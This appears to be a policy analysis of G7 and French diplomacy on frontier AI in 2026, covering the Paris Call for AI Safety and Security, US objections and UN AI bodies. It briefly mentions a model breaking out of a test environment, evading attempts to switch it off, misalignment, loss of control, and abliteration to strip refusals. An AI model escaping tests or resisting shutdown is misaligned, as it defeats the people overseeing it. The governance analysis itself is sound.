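### From a "platform" to the chair's statement of 20 October

Besides access, Macron wanted democracies to cooperate on security. At his closing press conference he said governments had to regulate frontier models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and people who could threaten cybersecurity, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He announced a platform for several democracies to set common standards and share what they learned about security, and he expected ministers to finish the work in September.

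Canada pushed in a similar direction. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board", an international body that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which coordinates national regulators but cannot overrule them. On the day of Solomon's talks, however, Trump promised to reject "globalist" control of AI.

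The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with the OECD present and the United States taking part. This time the chair's statement was specifically about frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the statement's contents based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The French chair again listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological misuse. It added a warning, which it had not included in May, that models could behave in unintended ways and that this could lead to a loss of human control. Ministers also discussed how developers could identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. The voluntary American arrangements already included pre-release measures, so the subject would not necessarily have offended Washington.

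The statement called for G7 members to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about risks and incidents. If a developer in one country discovers that its model has broken out of a test environment, officials elsewhere may be running the same model, or about to approve a similar one. Without an agreed channel, they may learn of the problem from the press. France pointed to work already under way in testing institutes, standards organisations, the OECD and the Hiroshima process, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, rather than proposing a new agency. The number of organisations reporting under the Hiroshima code had grown from 19 in April 2025 to 31 by October 2026, so that channel was working, although developers can still choose not to report.

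The most concrete idea was a dedicated high-level group. The G7 already had four channels for parts of the problem: a digital working group, a working group of cybersecurity agencies, the financial cyber experts and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track. A serious incident with a frontier model could concern all four at once, and none of them is in charge of the others. A high-level group could connect them quickly during a fast-moving incident. The ministers did not create the group. According to the statement, it was one of several possible ways to strengthen coordination that they had been able to consider.

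The document was a chair's statement, which commits only the presidency. Its text attributes the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier AI are inherently global to the French presidency, not to the G7 members together. The United States had accepted a joint text from the same ministers in May, so the change of form suggests that at least one member would not sign this one. But a presidency may also choose a chair's statement to save weeks of drafting, and there is no public record of a US refusal. Either way, the only agreed G7 text on frontier AI that the foreign ministers could build on in November was the paragraph from Évian.

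### The argument for treating frontier AI as a security problem

French officials did not publish their case as a single argument, but their statements from May to October fit together as follows:

1. The risks of frontier AI cross borders.
2. No state can manage those risks alone.
3. Dependence on a few American firms is itself a security risk.
4. The G7 democracies should therefore share information about risks, develop common standards and keep the best models available to one another.

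The evidence for the first premise is good. A flaw in a popular browser is the same in Paris and Tokyo, and someone using a model to attack it can be anywhere. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the Évian lunch that European and American financial systems "are interconnected", so a successful attack on banks on one side of the Atlantic would cost money on the other. Many AI harms stay within one country, such as a bad decision by a benefits office. The premise does not cover these, but it does not need to, because the French proposals of October were confined to frontier models.

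An opponent of the second premise can cite the French grievance. On 12 June a single US government department took two of the world's most capable models offline worldwide by sending a letter. The United States can evidently act alone against a model that an American company runs on its own servers. The EU also has some power, because it regulates the general-purpose models that companies offer on its market.

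But stopping a model is only part of managing the risk. The US government could not have recalled a model whose weights were already public, or given orders to a developer in China. It also could not patch computers in Italy, and it made that work harder by cutting off foreign defenders. The objection does not refute the weaker premise that no state can both control the dangerous uses and organise the defence alone, and that premise supports sharing information just as well.

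The third premise, until then only a worry, came true in June 2026. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels research centre, told ABC News that countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if someone cuts off their access to advanced models. As these models come to protect power grids and payment systems, losing them overnight becomes a security problem, much like losing a gas supply. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, adds that the order conflicted with other countries' growing ambitions for AI sovereignty.

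This premise implies a different policy from the other two. If the danger is that powerful models spread to the wrong people, governments should want few models, closely guarded, whereas if it is dependence, they should want more suppliers, preferably including some at home. A French or Canadian rival to Mythos would make its home country less vulnerable to an American ban, but it would also give attackers another set of weights to steal. The trusted partners scheme avoided this conflict by adding users but not developers, which left the dependence in place.

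### Objections to the French position

Critics can fairly suspect that France used "security" as a respectable name for industrial policy. Macron has campaigned for digital sovereignty for years, and his government has begun making civil servants replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system. He told the press in Évian that "we all want computing capabilities and data centres". His guests included Mistral, which would gain if Europe turned away from American suppliers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said his aim at the summit was to extend his company's "sovereign AI" partnerships to all G7 nations. And because most frontier developers are American, France could recommend strict safeguards for them at little cost to its own firms.

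The premises can be true even if France's motives are mixed. Mythos could exploit Firefox regardless of what Macron wanted for Mistral, and the US government also mixes security with commerce, as its export programme shows. Suspicion of French motives does matter when judging particular proposals. Sharing incident reports gives French industry no obvious advantage, so the case for it does not depend on trusting those motives. A preference for European suppliers needs separate proof that they are more secure, or at least less likely to disappear, and that the gain is worth using a weaker model. Critics cited by techpartner.news think Europe is years behind its American rivals.

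The Trump administration responded more bluntly to complaints about dependence, criticising Europe for lacking a robust AI industry of its own, Axios reported. The criticism is partly fair, but it amounts to advising Europe to pursue the sovereignty that makes Washington suspicious of European rules. It also does not help a country that needs to protect its hospitals this year.

A harder objection is that French officials, by insisting that frontier models threaten national security, strengthened the legal and political case for orders like the one of 12 June. Governments routinely keep such technology from foreigners, including allies. Macron's answer was that access should be limited to democracies rather than to the United States. This position was coherent, and von der Leyen supported it by arguing that European use of the best models served both sides. But the country that holds the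 technology decides who gets access, and France had no means of making Washington include it. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, observed the day after the summit ended that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping the rules for frontier AI.

The G7 was also an awkward place for the project. Bitter points out that the group excludes China, though Chinese companies build some of the most capable open models. The French could reply that governments share details of unpatched flaws only with those they trust, and that seven countries can agree on procedures faster than a hundred. But they could not claim that the United States would agree quickly, and any joint text required its consent. On 9 November France would also try the Paris Call, which did not depend on US consent. Its signatories endorsed AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available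 to all", in the words of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

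## Rubio's statement of 9 November and its two demands

The US government gave three different accounts of Rubio's purpose in Paris within four days. Only the last, which Rubio posted on X after landing, was about AI and the United Nations.

### Before the flight

The State Department announced the trip on Friday 6 November. According to *Рубио посетит Париж для участия во встрече глав МИД G7* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, the department's preview gave the dates and said that Rubio would advance American interests in his work with his G7 colleagues. That would describe almost any trip by a Secretary of State, and certainly any by Rubio, who told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June that American leadership "should always be on behalf of American interests" (Rubio, 2026).

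The second account came on Sunday 8 November, when Rubio left from Homestead Air Reserve Base in Florida. He wrote on X that the United States "will press for greater burden sharing from our partners" in dealing with global crises, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Global Security Demands Decisive Action* (2026). Burden sharing means dividing the costs of defence and aid among allies, and American officials generally use the term to mean that the allies should pay more. Rubio had made the same complaint in March, before the ministers' previous formal meeting. He pointed to how much the United States had given Kyiv and said that "Ukraine is not America's war", according to Kyiv Post's *Rubio Says Ukraine ‘Not America’s War’ Ahead of G7 Talks*.

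Rubio also spoke to reporters in Florida, mostly about the wars. Lee reported him saying that negotiators had made some progress on a postwar security arrangement for Ukraine but had finalised nothing. He saw no breakthrough coming on Iran, and he expected the allies to have many questions. Lee does not quote him on AI or the UN.

Rubio came nearest to either subject in a remark about the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crimes tribunal to which every G7 member except the United States belongs. The Trump administration has imposed sanctions on the court and some of its employees, and is trying to dismantle it. Rubio said that allies who disliked this should persuade the court "to wake up and realize" that it has no jurisdiction over citizens of non-member countries. The court's founding treaty gives it jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's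 nationality. The remark shows that Rubio wants international institutions to answer to governments, and that he objects when one of them tries to hold an American to account. It does not explain what he posted the next morning, because the ICC is not part of the UN.

### The post

Rubio landed at Le Bourget airport, outside Paris, on Monday 9 November. By about a quarter past nine local time, the Russian agency RIA Novosti had published a translation of his new post in *Рубио рассказал, что планируется обсудить на встрече глав МИД стран G7* (2026). In the two-sentence post, Rubio wrote that he had just arrived in France for the G7 foreign ministers' meeting and that "we" would focus on ensuring real accountability at the United Nations and promoting an innovation-first approach to securing the future of superintelligence.

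The post did not mention Ukraine, Iran or burden sharing. It also did not make clear who "we" were. Rubio may have meant the American delegation, which could choose its own priorities, or all the ministers, whose agenda the French had drawn up. EFE reported his words as a hope for the whole meeting. If that reading is right, Rubio's description of the meeting differed from his hosts'. Free Press Journal's summary of the programme lists AI among the threats the ministers would discuss, along with conflicts, energy supplies and the security of ports.

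Reporters close to Washington added the new subjects to the old ones. Curtis (2026) listed the priorities as AI, Iran, Ukraine and "UN reform" in *Marco Rubio Attends G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting. Here Are His Priorities*, an article for the conservative American site Townhall.

### What the AI demand committed the United States to

The sentence presents innovation as the means to a secure future. Both translations keep this meaning. The Russian refers to an approach that puts innovation first in order to secure the future, and the Spanish refers to an innovation agenda that would secure it. The Russian noun, *обеспечение*, means providing for something or guaranteeing it. A translator who thought Rubio meant protection against danger would probably have chosen another word. This is evidence of how a professional reader understood the phrase, not of what Rubio intended, but it fits the 2025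 Action Plan's emphasis on building quickly.

French officials argued instead that governments must first coordinate on the dangers, and that businesses and the public will then trust the technology enough to use it. The US and French governments could both say they wanted innovation and security, but they disagreed about whether security follows from faster development or has to be organised separately.

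Anthropic's Mythos model, the best example of innovation producing security, partly supports each view. Faster development gave defenders a better tool, as an innovation-first policy would predict, but they benefited most because Anthropic deliberately held the model back from the public while they used it.

Read with the rest of US policy, the post commits American negotiators to resisting mandatory approval of new models, but not to opposing voluntary testing or audits. An ally that wanted a G7 statement supporting audits could have cited the White House Accord to Rubio's delegation.

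Rubio named no proposal, institution, technical standard or deadline. He could have invited the allies to ask their own companies for the Accord's four layers of control, or offered a contact point in Washington for reporting incidents with frontier models. Either would have fit an innovation-first policy and required very little of the administration. A promise not to repeat June's cutoff of allies' access to American models would have been a larger concession, and it was probably what several of them most wanted to hear.

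A post written on arrival cannot be expected to have the detail of a negotiating text, but neither the State Department's preview nor the remarks in Florida supplied that detail. The vagueness also made the demand easy to satisfy. The digital ministers had already used the phrase "pro-innovation approach" in May, which was enough if Rubio wanted only favourable wording. If he wanted the other governments to rank innovation above security, he was asking France to reverse the policy of its whole presidency with seven weeks left.

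### What "real accountability" meant

Holding somebody accountable means making them explain their actions to someone who can impose a consequence. Rubio's phrase did not specify who would answer, to whom or for what. Because it appeared next to a phrase about AI, it can be read in two ways. It could mean that UN officials would answer to the member states for the organisation's budget, staff and programmes. It could also mean that AI developers, or the governments that supervise them, would answer to the world through the UN.

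The wording favours the first reading. Both translators wrote of accountability *in* the UN, which puts the organisation itself under scrutiny. Press accounts read it the same way. *Marco Rubio lleva al G7 debate sobre la ONU y la IA* (Solórzano, 2026) explained the phrase by noting that the Trump administration had questioned how the UN is managed, asked for more transparency and called for an end to bodies and programmes it considers unnecessary. Curtis's phrase "UN reform" also fits this reading. Associated Press' *G7 talks in Paris try to tackle unresolved global crises* (2026) listed international organisations, along with Ukraine and Iran, among the subjects on which the ministers were clearly divided.

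The second reading rests only on the position of the two phrases and on the growing international calls to regulate AI that Solórzano mentions in the same article. American policy is strong evidence against it, because an administration that rejects global governance of AI would be unlikely to ask the UN to supervise American companies.

Rubio's earlier statements are the best available evidence on this question. In January 2026, when Trump ordered the government out of 66 international organisations, Rubio said the administration had found them "mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", among other faults. Those are complaints about administration and spending. He also listed threats to American sovereignty, which is a complaint about power. The UN demand and the AI demand ultimately share that concern.

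In this dispute, "accountability" has also had the narrower meaning of consequences for UN staff. After Israel accused employees of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, of joining the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, UN investigators found that nine of them may have taken part, and the agency dismissed them. American critics thought this far too little. Trump ended US funding for the agency in February 2025, and many Republicans cite the case when they say UN staff escape consequences.

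### The dispute over money and mandates

By the time of the Paris meeting the United States had been leaving UN bodies for almost two years:

| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump orders withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which takes effect a year later |
| February 2025 | Trump ends US participation in the Human Rights Council and funding for UNRWA |
| July 2025 | The State Department announces that the US will leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, at the end of 2026 |
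| January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from 66 organisations, 31 of them UN entities |

The 31 UN entities include UN Women, the UN Population Fund and the convention under which governments negotiate on climate change. Some are offices inside the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot withdraw from an office as it would from a treaty. Trump's memorandum therefore defined withdrawal from a UN entity as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits.

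The United States gets more influence from its money than from membership of any single body. The General Assembly divides the UN's regular budget among members roughly according to their capacity to pay, with a maximum share of 22%, which the United States pays. For 2026 the budget was $3.45 billion and the American share was about $767 million. China's share is 20%, and the other six G7 countries together owe about 26%. The G7 is responsible for nearly half of the regular budget, which made it a sensible place for Rubio to raise the subject.

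In February 2026 the United States owed about $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget, more than 95% of what members had failed to pay. It owed roughly $2 billion more for peacekeeping. It paid about $160 million later that month. Secretary-General António Guterres had warned in January that the organisation faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July. An accounting rule made the situation worse because it requires the UN to return unspent money to its members at the end of a budget period, even when the money is unspent because a member never paid it.

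The administration wanted a smaller UN that concentrated on peace and security. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, called this going "back to basics". When the State Department pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian work in December 2025, far less than in earlier years, it told the agencies to "adapt, shrink or die". In January 2026 Trump founded the Board of Peace, an international body with himself as chairman, and said it might replace the UN; France declined to join.

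The United States could also influence who ran the UN next. Guterres's second term was to end on 31 December 2026. The Security Council recommends a successor to the General Assembly, and any of its five permanent members can veto a candidate. Three of the five, Britain, France and the United States, belong to the G7. Many governments thought it was Latin America's turn, but American diplomats told the Council in October 2025 that they wanted candidates from every region. One candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had led the UN's trade and development body, which was on Trump's January list. A government with a veto can ask each candidate what they would cut, which probably holds the UN to account more effectively than a G7 statement.

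Much of the American complaint is correct, and Guterres himself has supplied the evidence. In 2025 he reported that the UN system had supported 27,000 meetings in a year and that the Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports, one in five of which were downloaded fewer than 1,000 times. He had already begun a reform programme, UN80, and proposed cutting the 2026 regular budget by about 15% and its posts by almost a fifth.

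His defence was that the officials do what governments tell them. Almost every report and meeting exists because member states asked for it in a resolution, called a mandate, which the Secretary-General cannot cancel. On this view, real accountability at the UN would have to include the states that keep voting for new tasks and those that do not pay. The UN Charter says that members "shall" bear the organisation's expenses, and Guterres answered the January withdrawals by calling the contributions a legal obligation. Under the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

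American officials can reply that only withholding money has ever made the UN economise, and history gives them some support, since the UN created its internal oversight office in 1994 after pressure from Congress. But a threat to withhold works best when the other side knows what would end it, and unpredictable arrears cause waste because managers freeze hiring and cancel work halfway through. The arrears are also hard to reconcile with Rubio's post of 8 November. The allies he was about to press for greater burden sharing had mostly paid their UN dues, and the American debt was shrinking programmes they had helped to fund.

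France also wanted UN reform. Before the March meeting, which Rubio attended, the French Foreign Ministry's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026) put "renewed multilateralism" at the heart of the presidency, and the ministry's press kit listed the reform of global governance among the meeting's objectives. The two governments could have agreed on fewer reports and tighter budgets. But France wanted a leaner UN so that states would rely on it more, and little in the American record since January 2025 suggests the same purpose.

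### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

Both halves of the post apply to the UN, which was starting new work on AI while the US government was telling it to do less. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that created two bodies.

One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two can come from the same country. The panel reviews published research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and writes a summary report every year. The resolution requires the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

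The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society where the panel presents its report. The resolution set the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can write a binding rule, inspect a laboratory or delay a model.

The United States let the resolution pass but opposed what followed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 experts Guterres had proposed, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence,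 and said AI governance was not a matter for the UN "to dictate".

The panel has no legal power, so the charge of dictating makes more sense as a prediction about its influence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is also on Trump's January list, avoids prescribing policy too, yet its reports became the agreed factual basis for climate treaties that the Trump administration rejects. If an AI panel found that the most capable models needed independent testing before release, its report would not oblige anyone to test them, but governments that wanted such a rule would quote it. The administration intends to keep safeguards voluntary, so it has reason to worry about that.

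Lovelace also objected that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to spread their own model of surveillance and control, a complaint already made in the Action Plan. China does have influence in an organisation where every state has a vote. But the panel is a weak example of the problem, because its members do not represent governments and include two Americans and two Chinese. If Washington fears that Beijing will shape the Global Dialogue, staying away or voting no gives Beijing more room to do so.

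A better objection, which fits the accountability half of Rubio's post, is that an organisation short of cash and already producing too many reports should hesitate before commissioning another. Scientists were already writing the International AI Safety Report, which some thirty governments commissioned after Britain's 2023 summit. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the UN panel. Even a minister who supported AI regulation could ask what the second report would add.

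The administration seems willing to use the UN for particular tasks and technical standards, but it objects when the UN discusses how states should control AI. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN would play "a constructive role". His January list did not include the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, which has an American head and helps to organise the Global Dialogue.

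### Guterres's warning and the case for the UN

The dispute over control intensified in September 2026. On 16 September, RIA Novosti reported that Guterres had warned about what could follow if people lost control of AI. Trump had published his "hoax" posts two days earlier, and six days after the report he rejected "globalist" control at the UN. Guterres had made a related argument in 2025, when he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". He also wanted a treaty to ban weapons that choose and kill targets without human control.

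Guterres's warning does not by itself show that the UN should govern AI. Someone can consider loss of control a serious danger and still think that a body of 193 states, several of them hostile to one another, is too slow to prevent it. The companies that build frontier models are in a few countries, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those companies. The Americans had a fair point about speed, because the General Assembly took almost a year to create its panel after members first agreed to set one up, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

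Defenders of the UN's role answer that the states outside such an agreement would bear the consequences of its failures. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none. Only seven countries, the members of the G7, took part in all of them. The comparison is slightly unfair, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own and no other country could have joined it, but the figure of 118 is harder to dismiss. A government in that group may buy frontier models, or be attacked by someone using one, without any say in how developers test them.

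They can also cite an American precedent. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution was non-binding and heavily emphasized development. Joe Biden's diplomats evidently thought they could use the UN to spread American ideas about AI while giving up almost nothing. Rubio's department could likewise have used the Global Dialogue to argue for an innovation-first approach to an audience that included many of the countries it hoped would buy American technology.

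## The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed without the United States

On the day Rubio landed, Emmanuel Macron gathered governments, companies and researchers at the Élysée Palace, many of them by video, and published an international declaration on AI, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Any participant could sign it, and it needed neither a UN vote nor the consent of all seven G7 members. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies among the signatories. The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign.

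### The meeting at the Élysée

The Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation that Macron founded in 2018, opened the same day. Macron's guest list for the AI meeting may have grown late. On 6 November, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) previewed a gathering of European AI practitioners and researchers. By Monday there were about fifty participants, including the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). Representatives of the UN and the OECD took part, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of Macron's session with AI executives at Évian in June.

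Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States. Rubio was in Paris, but the Élysée does not list him as a participant. Bessent was a reasonable choice, because the leaders at Évian had referred AI to their finance ministers and his department was helping to develop the secret American benchmark for frontier models.

Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. This was an overstatement, since the United States signed nothing. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the priorities as independent public assessments of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

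### The three commitments

The Dutch government published the full text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration contains three commitments, with some parts made much firmer than others by their verbs and qualifying phrases.

Governments, researchers and developers promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named the risks of misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; growing autonomy; misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend; and loss of control. The French chair had warned of loss of control in October, but only in its own name. Three weeks later, five other governments and several leading developers endorsed the same warning.

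Much of the technical work would go through existing bodies, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where government testers from several countries, including the United States, compare methods. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outsiders could then compare results from different developers more easily. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive". Instructions for making a pathogen should not be published, but a company might also label a result sensitive because its model did worse than a rival's.

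**Responsibility.** The strongest sentence in the declaration commits all the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities would oversee a model throughout its life, and independent third parties would evaluate it. The developers then made three promises of their own:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
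- They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices.
- They will build mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The second promise is weaker than the sentence before it, which calls for independent evaluation without such qualifications. A company could cite "where appropriate" to turn an evaluator away, and one that already chooses its own testers could cite existing practices.

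The shutdown promise is more specific. It covers internal use, which matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before releasing it to the public. The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model whose weights are already public. Developers only "acknowledge" the related danger of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

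Developers also recognised that they need continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new abilities and reporting lines that protect their researchers. Governments recognised the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The third commitment is to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and of quickly sharing news of serious cyber incidents, failures of control and earlier warning signs. They also see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. They agreed that rapid alerts are essential, but not to build a new system for them. Governments made one firmer promise, to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

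France had a recent reason to want faster warnings. Open Magazine reported that it was accusing Iran of an October cyberattack on refrigeration at about 700 shops, which spoiled food and caused fires. Whether or not the attackers used AI, a neighbouring country whose shops had the same equipment would have wanted to know within hours.

### Who signed and who did not

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published this list on 9 November:

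- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

The declaration remained open to new signatures, and the official lists soon differed. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. There is good reason to doubt the three added states, two of them in the G7, whose signatures would have been a considerable success for Macron. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders the Élysée named as participants, so an official may have mistaken an attendance list for a list of signatories.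 *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer cooperation but did not sign. *PM call with President Macron of France* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that Andy Burnham thanked Macron and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but does not mention a signature. Stanciuc, writing several hours after the Dutch list appeared, still counted six states.

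| G7 member | At the meeting, according to the Élysée | Government signed | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Prime minister | Yes | Cohere |
| France | President, as host | Yes | Mistral AI |
| Germany | Not listed | No | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Not listed | No | Domyn |
| Japan | Prime minister | Probably not; only the Dutch list includes it | Sakana AI |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Unconfirmed; only the Dutch list includes it | Synthesia |
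| United States | Treasury Secretary | No | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Only two of the seven G7 governments definitely signed, but at least one company from every G7 country did. The European Union is not listed as a signatory. Every company Macron had invited to Évian signed except Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open models, also signed.

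If Britain did not sign the Paris Call, the text's content makes that hard to explain. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* reported that Burnham was proposing a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. All three are close to promises in the Paris Call. Burnham may have preferred to reserve Britain's support for his own proposal.

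The American companies could sign without defying their government, because a voluntary promise breaks no US law. Signing also added fairly little to their obligations, since the EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents, at least for the European market.

Google and Meta have the same European obligations, and neither can object in principle to outside scrutiny, since both had accepted external auditors under the White House Accord. Meta's absence from the Paris Call is consistent with its refusal in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Google signed that code, so its absence is more surprising. China did not sign the Paris Call either.

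### "Innovation" in the Paris Call

The Paris Call does not use the word "superintelligence", and Rubio could have accepted much of its opening. The signatories describe AI as a driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress" and want to protect society while enabling "research, innovation and the wider use of AI". They repeat the point in the next sentence, which refers to "widespread adoption", and mention innovation again when they defend open-weight models. They also want clearer liability laws, partly to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

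The Paris Call differs from the American position in the role it gives to governments. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance, whereas under the Accord auditors report to a company's own directors. The signatories list a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" first among their points of agreement. Macron could keep such language because the Paris Call, unlike the joint declaration of the seven foreign ministers, did not need American consent.

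The difference is smaller in practice than the wording suggests. A national authority may "recognize" a standard it did not write, so Washington could have recognized the Accord's four layers of control and called that compliance. The United States also has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models. Until it has one, OpenAI can keep this promise at home without changing anything. The sentence would constrain American companies only once a government wrote a demanding standard, which the Trump administration has tried to prevent.

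Washington's reason for not signing can only be inferred, but several passages would have been difficult for it to accept. American companies build most of the leading models, so they would be the most likely defendants under laws on cross-border damage. The signatories also declare that no state can manage all the risks alone, and they cite as part of the groundwork a UN Security Council meeting on AI held on 23 September, the day after Trump rejected "globalist" control.

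The word "verification" may have been another problem. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both list it among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text omits it. Canada posted its text about an hour before the Élysée's English version went online, so it may have used an earlier draft. In arms control, verification means checking that other parties keep their promises, often by inspection. A government that opposes international authority over its companies would notice the word, even in a text that sets up no inspectors.

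The Paris Call was non-binding, as was the text the United States had endorsed in New Delhi in February, and signing it would have given American officials more influence over the common evaluation framework. But the New Delhi text stressed growth and access, and the 2025 Action Plan had specifically criticized vague codes of conduct. Washington also wanted allies to join arrangements that it led. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days after the Élysée meeting that this was not easy either.

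### No deadlines and no common limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories had agreed on no shared risk limits. The text supports both criticisms. The signatories call for "tangible and immediate results" but set no deadlines. They also set no penalties for breaking a promise and name no body to check compliance.

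A risk limit is a point at which a developer must stop. For example, a developer might have to stop if there is evidence that a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon or evade its developer's attempts to switch it off. Without a common limit, each company decides how much danger to accept. The missing limit also weakens the shutdown promise, because developers agreed to build the switch but not on when to use it.

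In this respect the Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which its signatories cited as groundwork. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, promised to define thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, but all of them accepted a condition for stopping. The Paris signatories did not restate that condition.

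The organisers defended their work in general terms and did not answer CeSIA's complaint about enforcement. The Élysée announced "concrete actions", and Macron argued that developers must anticipate and control risks as they build the technology, and that everyone must act together.

A better defence of going ahead without the United States is the earlier Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace, which Macron launched in 2018. Microsoft, Google and Facebook signed it. The first Trump administration did not, but the United States joined in 2021 under Joe Biden. A new government can sign an open declaration later, which it cannot do with a G7 text. Governments and criminals nevertheless went on attacking computer networks after 2018 much as before.

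A technical argument also supports postponing common limits. They are of little use until governments' test results are comparable, so it makes sense to agree on measurements first. That would justify leaving the limits out of a first declaration, but not leaving out a date for the measurements.

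## The AI session, the ministers' responses and the joint declaration

The G7 foreign ministers needed American consent for a joint text, as Macron had not for his Paris Call, and the US government had just turned down France's most concrete idea for the group. They still agreed on a joint declaration with a short passage on frontier AI, in which they listed ways that hostile states and criminals could misuse it and promised to keep talking.

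### The group that Washington turned down

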